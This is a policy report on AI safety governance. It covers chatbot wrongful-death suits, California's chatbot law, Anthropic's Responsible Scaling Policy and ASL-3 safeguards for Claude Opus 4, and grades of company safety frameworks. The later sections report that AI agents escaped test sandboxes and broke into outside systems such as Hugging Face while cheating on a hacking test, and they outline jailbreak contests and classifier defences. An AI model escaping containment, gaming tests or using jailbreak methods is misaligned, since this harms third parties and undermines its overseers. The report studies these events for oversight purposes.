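In a Californian design-defect case, a jury can weigh a design's risks against its benefits and ask whether a safer design was feasible. The copyright allegation helps the Raines because it suggests that OpenAI could already have cut off dangerous conversations. Lawyers for another family make a similar argument about a woman with epilepsy who died after ChatGPT allegedly planned her withdrawal from medication. They point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models treat copyright as a firm limit but medical advice as a weaker one, according to IBTimes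 UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Arguments like these push companies to protect life at least as firmly as copyright, but they may also lead companies to publish less about their safeguards.

OpenAI has disputed the basis for strict liability by arguing, in suits over a shooting at Florida State University, that ChatGPT can't count as a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If courts agree, families could still claim negligence. For either claim, they would have to prove causation, which is difficult when someone was suicidal before using the chatbot. Under California law, the defendant's conduct must have been a substantial factor in the harm but need not have been the only cause.

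Courts can award families compensation and order a company to hand over internal test results and messages that no voluntary report would include. Each judgment also gives other developers a better idea of what reasonable care requires. But a settlement can end a case before a verdict and keep the evidence private.

Lawsuits are also slow. Sixteen months after Adam Raine died, the coordinated cases had only reached the stage of choosing lead lawyers. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o, the model at the centre of many of the claims, from its consumer app. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, one of the rulings so far let two suits over the same murder-suicide continue side by side, without deciding fault. A court can order changes that protect future users, but only after someone sues, which in a wrongful-death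 case means after someone has died. Legislators have written separate duties for catastrophic risks, where waiting for the first victims would be even worse.

State governments can sue without waiting for a bereaved family to do so. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They alleged that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. Such consumer-protection claims usually depend on whether the company misled the public, so the states may not have to prove what caused a particular death.

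### California's chatbot law and the federal inquiry

California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and they must publish its details. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that they are talking to a machine.

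The law defines the reminder precisely, but for the protocol it mostly requires a process, without setting how often the safeguard must work or how long into a conversation it must keep working. From July 2027 operators must report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. A rising number could mean better detection, more people in distress or a banner that appears too readily. The extra duties for minors depend on what the operator knows about a user's age, which gives companies some reason not to find out.

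People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law may affect ordinary negligence cases too. Four of the eight cases in the plaintiffs' motion use a theory called negligence per se, in which a plaintiff asks the court to treat the defendant's breach of a law as carelessness. If the law set a clear duty, future plaintiffs would have to argue less about what reasonable care required. But a company could answer that it had a protocol and followed it, even if the protocol was poor.

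The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, can demand information from companies without waiting for a lawsuit or accusing them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it used this power to order seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of their companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The commission can therefore compare the companies' internal tests while there is still time to change a product. But an inquiry sets no standard by itself, and this one focuses on minors.

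## Claude Opus 4: protections switched on under uncertainty (May 2025)

A safety framework lets a developer decide in advance what it will do about the gravest harms. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised not to train or release models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On 22 May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models had, although it did not know whether the model needed them.

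### Thresholds and levels

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when Opus 4 came out, pairs capability thresholds with required safeguards. The threshold relevant to Opus 4 concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The baseline for comparison is what the same people could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year.

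Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Each level has a deployment standard, which covers misuse of the model by people with access to it, and a security standard, which covers theft of the model's weights. Level 2, the baseline for all Anthropic models before Claude Opus 4, includes refusal training and defences against opportunistic thieves. Level 3 adds defences against persistent misuse and better-equipped thieves. A capability threshold can require one standard without the other. For instance, a model able to replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher would need Level 3 security but not Level 3 deployment protections.

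The policy also required staff to show that a notably more capable model was well below every threshold before keeping it at Level 2. They had to test a version without refusal training, since a jailbreak or a thief could remove that protection. If they couldn't show that the model was well below a threshold, Anthropic would treat it as though it had crossed that threshold. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, also an employee, made the decision. They then reported it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy.

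If Level 3 wasn't ready in time, Anthropic could use a stopgap, such as switching to a weaker model for dangerous topics. Failing that, it promised to withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training of any comparably capable model until Level 3 security was in place.

### Why Opus 4 got Level 3

Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's previous leading model, had stayed at Level 2 but improved on tests that stand in for work on biological weapons. At that point, Anthropic decided to prepare Level 3 protections for its next top model whether or not the tests required them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tests. Some outside testers also reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time magazine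 that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to make something like COVID with Opus 4's help (Lovely, 2025, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*).

None of this established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic was still evaluating the model at release and kept the option of returning to Level 2 if the results were reassuring, but they never became clear enough for that. Nine months later, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in its announcement of a new version of the policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger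 models are available by the time the trials finish.

Acting without proof makes sense when one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. Suppose the extra safeguards cost *C* and would prevent expected harm *H* if the model is dangerous. They are worth having if the probability of danger is greater than *C*/*H*. If *H* is a thousand times *C*, the threshold is 1 in 1,000, so a test that leaves a 5% chance that the model is dangerous falls far short of justifying Level 2. Anthropic never published such a calculation, but its rule has the same effect because doubt counts as a reason for more protection.

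### What the deployment standard covers

Level 3 requires Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. Anthropic interpreted "robust" in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Because it judged that nobody could reliably quantify the risk, it required itself to identify the most likely ways that AI could help someone obtain a CBRN weapon and put significant obstacles in their way. It considered stricter readings, such as guarding against every route or stopping every attack, but rejected them because it judged that the benefit would not justify the burden. In the same report, Anthropic concluded that it had met the standard as it had interpreted it.

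The main threat it considered is a person with little expertise who finds a universal jailbreak online and uses it for weeks or months. Experts had told Anthropic that making these weapons is slow and prone to failure, so a novice would need dozens of answers. The safeguards are weaker against someone who needs only a little help, or who takes an unusual route to a weapon. They aren't meant to withhold single facts that are commonly available, as Anthropic wrote when it announced Level 3. The threshold covers four kinds of weapon, but the new classifiers at first dealt only with biological ones.

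To build these classifiers, Anthropic described which uses were prohibited, borderline and plainly acceptable. It generated artificial requests and answers of each kind, then trained language models to tell them apart. More powerful classifiers, which are too slow for live use, search conversations afterwards. They can reveal jailbreaks and show how often the live system blocks harmless work.

Scientists with a legitimate need can ask for an exemption. Anthropic checks that their organisation is genuine, has basic security and has followed Anthropic's rules, then lifts some of the blocks and keeps monitoring. It also pays outside firms to look for exempt customers' leaked credentials on black markets.

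A bug bounty pays $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on its quality. If finding one takes about 50 hours of skilled work, the top reward comes to $520 an hour. The bounty only helps if criminals don't pay more, so Anthropic planned to watch black-market prices and raise the reward if necessary.

When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can have a language model write many variations and retrain the classifier to block them. It tested this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks, split by date. Training on variations of the first half cut the success rate of the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took 30–40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. But on a set of legitimate expert-level biology questions, the share that the test classifier wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

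### How good was the evidence?

The most persuasive evidence came from a public contest to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. They needed about 50 hours on average, and none took less than an estimated 33. An earlier study with 405 invited testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours. The contest showed that such jailbreaks exist but take skill and patience to find.

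However, the contestants attacked a different system from the one that protected Opus 4. The released classifiers were smaller, and Anthropic had aimed for fewer false positives. Either difference could make them easier to beat. They also covered biology, and the earlier study had found that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others. Anthropic warned that the released system might be less robust.

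Anthropic also argued that a jailbreak makes the model less useful. It compared the contestants' answers with those of a model that had no safeguards. On one question the jailbroken answers scored 6.0 on average and the unguarded ones 9.6. Anthropic described the unguarded scores as consistently much higher, but in its own results the jailbroken answers scored higher on one of the eight questions, by 4.8 to 4.4. The contestants also moved on as soon as they reached the passing mark, as Anthropic acknowledged, so a patient attacker might have got more detail.

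Anthropic's tests of the classifiers it planned to release were encouraging. It disguised 25 harmful biology questions using known jailbreak techniques, which gave about 10,000 test prompts, and the system blocked 99.7% of them. The system also blocked 98.3% of the successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for the older system, so it missed about a quarter as many. But both tests reused old attacks, so they didn't measure how well the system blocks new techniques, which are the main danger.

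Anthropic expected good, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on 1 day in every 5 to 10, or less often. Over a three-month weapons project, 1 day in 5 to 10 would mean 9 to 18 days of access. Someone who needed dozens of answers could save up the questions and ask them all on those days. The estimate is reassuring only if the attacker also needs help in between, for example because a failed experiment raises new questions. Such a need fits what the experts told Anthropic, but the company admitted that it had no confident view on how much a novice could gain from a short burst of access. Outsiders can't work this out either, because Anthropic withheld the details of the attacks it had in mind to avoid helping anyone carry them out.

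### Protecting the weights

The security standard requires Anthropic to be highly protected against most attempts to steal the model's weights. It covers attempts by criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and some employees, but not by a state that specifically targets the company or by roughly ten private groups with similar resources.

Anthropic used more than 100 new controls to meet it. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Company devices block unapproved software. The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A thief could copy a hypothetical one-terabyte file in about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but would need more than 11 days at one megabyte per second, which would give the security team time to notice.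 In May 2025 the limits were preliminary, and Anthropic did not yet claim that they were low enough to make theft very difficult.

One requirement was numerical. Anthropic had expected Level 3 security to need roughly 5–10% of its employees, and it reported 5.2%.

### Did the bar move?

On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider, defined as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. "Sophisticated" therefore refers to an employee's access rather than skill. Critics objected that nobody outside the company knew how many people the exclusion covered, and that a company shouldn't relax a requirement just before it has to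 meet it.

Anthropic (2026) calls the revision "minor" on its page listing the policy's versions, and gives its reasoning in the change log of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The danger at this threshold comes from many people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so excluding them hardly affects the risk.

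Few employees could take the model's weights, but a single one who published them would give everyone an unguarded model permanently, whereas Anthropic can patch a jailbreak. In its safeguards report, the company thought this unlikely, partly because it expected to notice and get the copies taken down. That would be hard once people had downloaded them. The two-person rule still applied to these employees, but Anthropic no longer had to show that its defences would stop them. It hasn't published enough to tell whether Opus 4 would have met the older standard.

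Lovely found that Anthropic had earlier backed away from a 2023 promise to define Level 4, including tests that would warn of its approach, by the time it reached Level 3. When Opus 4 came out, the policy contained thresholds for Level 4 but neither the detailed warning tests nor the safeguards. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 text was "outdated" and that changes needed the board's approval. In its change log for March 2025, Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities don't fall neatly into levels, so it would review all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This is a reasonable way to organise the tests, but it meant that Anthropic would have had no finished standard to apply if Opus 4 had needed Level 4.

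Anthropic has also changed the policy after failing to follow it. In 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that rushing made the testing worse. That may be right, but an outside regulator would at least have asked whether the company could hire more testers.

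### Dropping the promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The 2023 version had required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI points out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that some of these recommendations had been commitments in the old policy. Anthropic still promises to keep protections at least as strong as Level 3 against chemical and biological weapons. For more dangerous abilities, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, but does not promise to stop if it can't make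 that argument itself.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic added that the American government had moved slowly on safety, and that it might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined Level 4 loosely enough to comply, but thought this would betray the policy's purpose. Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

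The argument about competition may well be correct for any one company, but every leading developer can make it, and if they all do, nobody pauses. One way to avoid this is to promise to pause if others behave well too. Version 3.0 contains two such promises, both for models that could greatly accelerate research. Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead and can't yet show that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Neither promise applies in a close race against even one careless rival, when the temptation to skimp on safety is likely to be strongest.

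The change was less abrupt than some headlines suggested. A footnote in version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, though Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the government to act. The 2026 rewrite made this exception the normal position. Later updates added that Anthropic remained free to pause and would "strongly consider" doing so in other circumstances, a statement of intent that is hard to hold Anthropic to.

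The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. In its defence, Anthropic announced the change before reaching the levels it expected to struggle with, and explained why. But people who had trusted Anthropic because of its promise to pause had relied on a commitment that the company could withdraw when it became difficult to keep.

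The rewrite also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not "hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal system that found jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished this work in October 2026, almost three months early. Nonbinding targets can evidently lead to results, though Anthropic again assessed its own work.

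### Crossing a threshold on expectation

In November 2026 Anthropic again acted before it had proof, this time over AI that speeds up AI research. Under version 3.4, the company crosses the threshold for such AI if it sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they did without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly be a substantial cause, and further acceleration must look likely. If capabilities normally grow ninefold a year by the company's measure, doubling the pace means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, and conceded that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

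At the start of November the company told prospective investors that it might be about to meet the definition. It also disclosed that Claude had written more than 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, it said that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the two statements are compatible because the documentation concerns a single model, while the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research. The outside evaluator METR had already estimated a speed-up of about two times, Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards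 Potential RSI in 2027*.

Counting expectations makes sense because the data Anthropic uses to measure its progress arrive late. If Anthropic waited to observe a dramatic acceleration, it would notice only after the acceleration had happened.

Crossing this threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, closer monitoring of its own development work and an outside review of its risk reports. Version 2.2 had a similar threshold that also counted projected progress. Crossing it would have required at least enough security to stop thieves working for a state, which is now among the recommendations for the industry. The old threshold was defined differently, as roughly a thousandfold gain in a year, so Anthropic might not have met it. Still, a company that had kept the 2025 policy would have had to ask whether it could continue at all.

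Anthropic also told investors it was considering another update to the policy, to keep humans in charge of developing its models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the filing to mean that the company will slow down only together with the rest of the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now sets out principles for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

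### What the advance commitment achieved

Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build better classifiers, and the timing supports this. The company was already testing the Level 3 classifiers on Sonnet 3.7, which didn't need them, because it expected that the next model might. Nobody can say how much of this work it would have done without the policy, but a promise tied to a launch gives safety staff a deadline that the rest of the company also has to care about. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish their frameworks.

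Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but that mostly failed. The company blames the same ambiguity that led it to add safeguards to Opus 4. A company that can't rule out a danger has good reason to pay for its own safeguards, but its uncertainty is a weak public argument for restricting everyone else.

Anthropic kept its commitment at Level 3, which it says it could meet alone and at reasonable cost, but relaxed it at the higher levels, where keeping it might have meant falling behind competitors. Anthropic's own board could approve the change, and the company faced no penalty beyond damage to its reputation. Publishing the text made that damage more likely because anyone could compare the versions. Critics spotted the new footnote on insiders within about a week.

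## Twelve company safety frameworks graded, and whether AI risks get too little scrutiny

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies, including Anthropic, against a standard taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The highest score was 34%. All twelve companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework, and six others that made the same promise had not kept it when the grading was done. The graders worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk.

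### How the grading worked

The standard has 65 criteria in four areas: finding risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable and measuring it, reducing the risk, and governance (who makes the decisions and who checks them). Each area counts for a quarter of the total, and criteria judged more important carry more weight within their area. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework never mentioned the subject and 100% if its treatment was exemplary. Saying that the company "will" do something scored higher than saying it "may". One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more then checked that the marks were consistent between companies.

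Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, was third with 24%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%.

| Area | Median | Highest company | Best marks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Setting limits and measuring risk | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 28% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
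| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 51% |

The last column combines the best marks any company earned on each criterion. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 51%, nearly three times the median. The true figure must be slightly higher, because the column lists 28% for measuring risk, which is the same as OpenAI's own score. Meta beat OpenAI on one part of that area, so the best marks combined must exceed 28%.

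Each of these commitments already appears in at least one company's published framework, so the others can't easily claim that they are impossible to write, though keeping them may be harder. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five leading developers, and a company with weaker models may promise more because it doesn't expect to have to deliver soon. The gap is widest in governance, where developers could copy risk committees and internal auditors from banks but mostly haven't. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

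The ranking depends on the weights. Without governance, OpenAI would come first and G42 would drop from third to fifth. (SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the authors disclose.) Other raters also count published research and test results. One of them, AI Lab Watch, put Google DeepMind far ahead of Meta, but here Meta is one point ahead. The low scores are more robust than the ranking. No company scored above 49% in any of the four areas, so no reweighting of them could raise any company's total to 50%.

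### A promise that nobody can check

Google DeepMind dropped its commitment to update safety cases in version 3.0 of its framework. Version 2.0 said that the company's safety case for a model "will be updated" through simulated attacks and new analysis of threats. Version 3.0 says that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring".

If a year passes without an update, the company may have monitored the model closely and found nothing, or it may hardly have looked. The sentence doesn't specify who decides what is necessary or which finding would force an update, and outsiders don't see the monitoring. Even if the company found a serious problem and did nothing, it could point out that it had only said "may".

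Some commitments are much easier to check. Naver, a South Korean company, specifies evaluations every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks as well as its bug bounty does, and published a deadline and a test for that goal in advance.

No company sets a measurable pass mark for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, according to Stelling and colleagues. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk not already on its list. All twelve scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

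Companies can also remove a threshold from a framework after one of their models has exceeded it. xAI's draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final version, published in August, left the thresholds out and replaced a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" with "we may notify". xAI may have had a good reason for these changes, but it didn't publish one. Anthropic did give reasons when it dropped its promise to pause, so critics could dispute them.

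### Published text and actual practice

One objection to all these grades is that a company may do more than its framework says. Its lawyers may prefer to put less in writing. According to Inc. Russia, Lily Li, who founded the law firm Metaverse Law, argues that companies could face false-advertising suits if they break very specific public promises. California's Senate Bill 53 may also encourage vague frameworks, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, and a vague one is harder to violate.

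A company may also do less than its framework says. xAI's framework had promised to share test results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and also that they graded whether a commitment was present, not its quality. A company could earn a high mark for defining a capability threshold even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model stayed below it.

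They answer the objection by arguing that frameworks are supposed to let outsiders hold a company to account, and good practice that stays private can't do that. This seems right, but it means that a score of 18% indicates how little an outsider can verify, not how likely the company is to cause a disaster.

In August 2026 Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices for frontier AI, graded five developers on six practices for keeping control of their own models. These include logging what models do inside the company, halting them when suspicious behaviour increases, and allowing independent checks. Guidelight also looked for a containment plan for a model that tries to evade human control, setting out what access the company will revoke, who may keep working with the model, and when to shut it down.

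On containment, OpenAI got the highest grade, 3 out of 5, and Anthropic and Meta got the lowest, according to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026). OpenAI had published no formal plan either, but it earned its grade because it had repeatedly halted work, including model training, after security incidents and had described what had to happen before work resumed. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former OpenAI safety researcher, linked the improved grade to what OpenAI disclosed after one of its models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI therefore scored well partly because a public accident gave it more to disclose than a developer whose models had never escaped would have had.

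OpenAI replied that it has a process for restricting a model's permissions, suspending its work or taking it offline, and has used this process. Google said the grades didn't reflect all of its safety measures, but didn't answer when asked whether it had an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one and referred to its existing system for assessing risks. Guidelight used only public material and doesn't claim that a company without a public plan has no plan. Still, Google and Meta could have answered yes without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

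### When a rival's conduct lowers the bar

Several frameworks allow a company to accept more risk if its competitors already do. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a footnote to this effect, and OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. Google DeepMind added one in version 3.0. Meta's threshold has much the same effect because it applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which a model can't do if a rival's model already enables it.

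The argument for these clauses is that safeguards prevent little harm when an attacker can easily go elsewhere. Suppose 100 people want help making a weapon, and a competitor releases an equally capable model without protections. If 95 switch to the competitor, the first company's safeguards stop only five people, while turning away many harmless users. The Frontier Model Forum adds that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

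Each company can then cite the others as a reason to drop its own safeguards, and the excuse gets better with each company that does. Once every company has dropped them, all 100 would-be attackers have a model that will help them. A company that restored its safeguards alone would stop almost nobody, though the companies could stop most of the 100 if they restored them together. Each company may therefore be right that its own safeguards make little difference, even though the joint result is far worse than it needed to be.

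The argument also assumes that the competitor's model will stay unprotected. The competitor might fix the problem in a week, or a regulator might force it to. If the first company has relaxed its safeguards by then, its own model becomes the easy option for attackers. A clause that expired as soon as the competitor improved would partly avoid this problem.

AI companies have certainly weakened their commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the largest companies diluted important safety promises while their models became more powerful. It summarises a July report by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, in which the highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+. The clauses about rivals are much less clearly the cause of this decline. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping the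 promise to pause, but it dropped the promise by rewriting the policy, not by invoking the footnote.

### Why scrutiny may fall short of the stakes

Developers hold most of the evidence about their own models, and the law lets them keep much of it private. California requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but only those that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, notes that the law expressly excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running when its models escaped. State officials therefore can't know how often models have escaped during tests at companies that chose not to disclose it. Leading developers have promised the White House that they will accept outside auditors. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that developers still have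 considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks outsiders investigate and what they publish.

Much of the harm falls on people who have no say in the developer's decisions. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, while trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability. Anthropic has disclosed that Claude models escaped test environments that were supposed to be sealed and entered outside organisations' systems.

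The imbalance would be far greater in a catastrophe. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and even $100 billion is 100,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation. Victims could sue for much more than the fine, but a company can't pay more than it has. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews a proposed blueprint for federal oversight, identifies liability for severe harm as the part that would give the other duties consequences. The blueprint states this liability only as a principle, and someone still has to write a standard a court could apply.

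Competition gives developers a reason to avoid promises that could delay them. On committing to stop development if safeguards prove inadequate, the best four companies scored only 50%. One of them, xAI, writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Competition could explain such weak commitments, but a simpler explanation is that companies don't yet know which dangers would justify stopping. Anthropic's own account of competitive pressure is useful evidence, but it isn't independent, since a company that relaxes a promise would rather blame its rivals. A stronger test would be whether developers that delay a release for safety reasons lose customers or staff as a result.

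Government agencies may be unable to check what the companies tell them. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a mandatory check before release would bind only "in proportion to CAISI’s capacity", and that CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. This is a judgement about what the job requires and doesn't show that CAISI is short of staff. The institute also suggests that the job is manageable. Because there are only about five frontier developers, it thinks government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

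Europe's example is a reason not to expect too much from rules alone. The European Union leads in regulating AI safety, yet its top developer, Mistral, came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Mistral was also one of the six companies that had not published the framework they promised in Seoul.

Finally, people can learn little about the risk of a rare catastrophe until one happens. Suppose one group of experts puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. The chance of ten years without one is about 90% if the first group is right and 99% if the second is. Someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to be right should favour the second by only about 52 to 48 after ten years without a catastrophe. In practice the record would be even less informative, because the models would have changed completely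 during those ten years.

Aviation gets around this problem by studying near misses as well as crashes. The closest AI equivalent of a near miss is a model escaping from a test and doing limited damage, and California's reporting duty does not cover such events.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the evidence dilemma is worst for the risks that scientists understand least. It finds the evidence already robust for some risks, including harms from AI-generated media and weaknesses in computer security. Policymakers have little reason to keep waiting on those. For the rarest disasters, the arithmetic above suggests that waiting may not bring much evidence. That is a much stronger argument for measures that are easy to reverse and produce information, such as a duty to report escapes during tests, than for expensive, permanent restrictions.

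### The case against more scrutiny of catastrophic risks

Many people think catastrophic risks from AI already get too much attention. Their most basic objection is that these risks are speculative. A forecast of disaster usually depends on several assumptions and fails if any one of them is wrong. If five independent assumptions each have a 50% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 3%. Supporters of precaution reply that even 3% is too high when the harm is enormous. But the same reply could justify almost any precaution, however burdensome, since someone can always imagine a larger harm to make up for a smaller probability.

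Cohere takes this view of some risks in its framework. It excludes AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves because it considers studies of how likely this is "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Cohere had the lowest total in the SaferAI study but the highest mark for prioritizing harms by likelihood and severity. A company that concentrates on likely harms may be managing risk sensibly and still score badly on a test designed around catastrophes.

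The events of 2026 weaken this objection for one kind of risk. Inc. Russia reports that during safety tests, systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gained internet access that their developers hadn't intended and broke into outside systems. The risk that a model can get past its developer's controls and attack someone else's computers is no longer speculative, which makes Cohere's doubts about AI systems acting on their own harder to maintain. But these incidents don't show that a model would try to take power or resist permanent shutdown. They also have no bearing on whether a chatbot can help a novice make a biological weapon, which depends on laboratory work that the tests didn't involve.

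Another objection is that catastrophic risks draw attention away from harms that are already happening. Legislators, journalists and safety staff have limited time, and work on hypothetical pandemics leaves less of it for suicidal users or sexual images made without consent. The frameworks give this objection some support, since most of the twelve companies monitor only two to four kinds of risk. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which is best known for warning about catastrophe, also flagged the industry's move into military AI as an emerging source of current harm.

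The two concerns don't always compete, though. California's law on frontier models and its law on companion chatbots both came into force in 2026. Some measures would also help with both concerns, because a regulator that can demand internal test results can demand them for suicide risks as well as bioweapons. The escapes of 2026 add to the list of present harms, but they don't settle this dispute because they can't show how much attention each harm deserves.

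The last objection is about motive. In July 2026 Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, called for industry-wide safety standards, warning that models can hack systems, blackmail users and attempt to improve themselves (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*). Both SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute rank Anthropic first, so a standard based on current best practice would probably be easier for Anthropic to meet than for its competitors.

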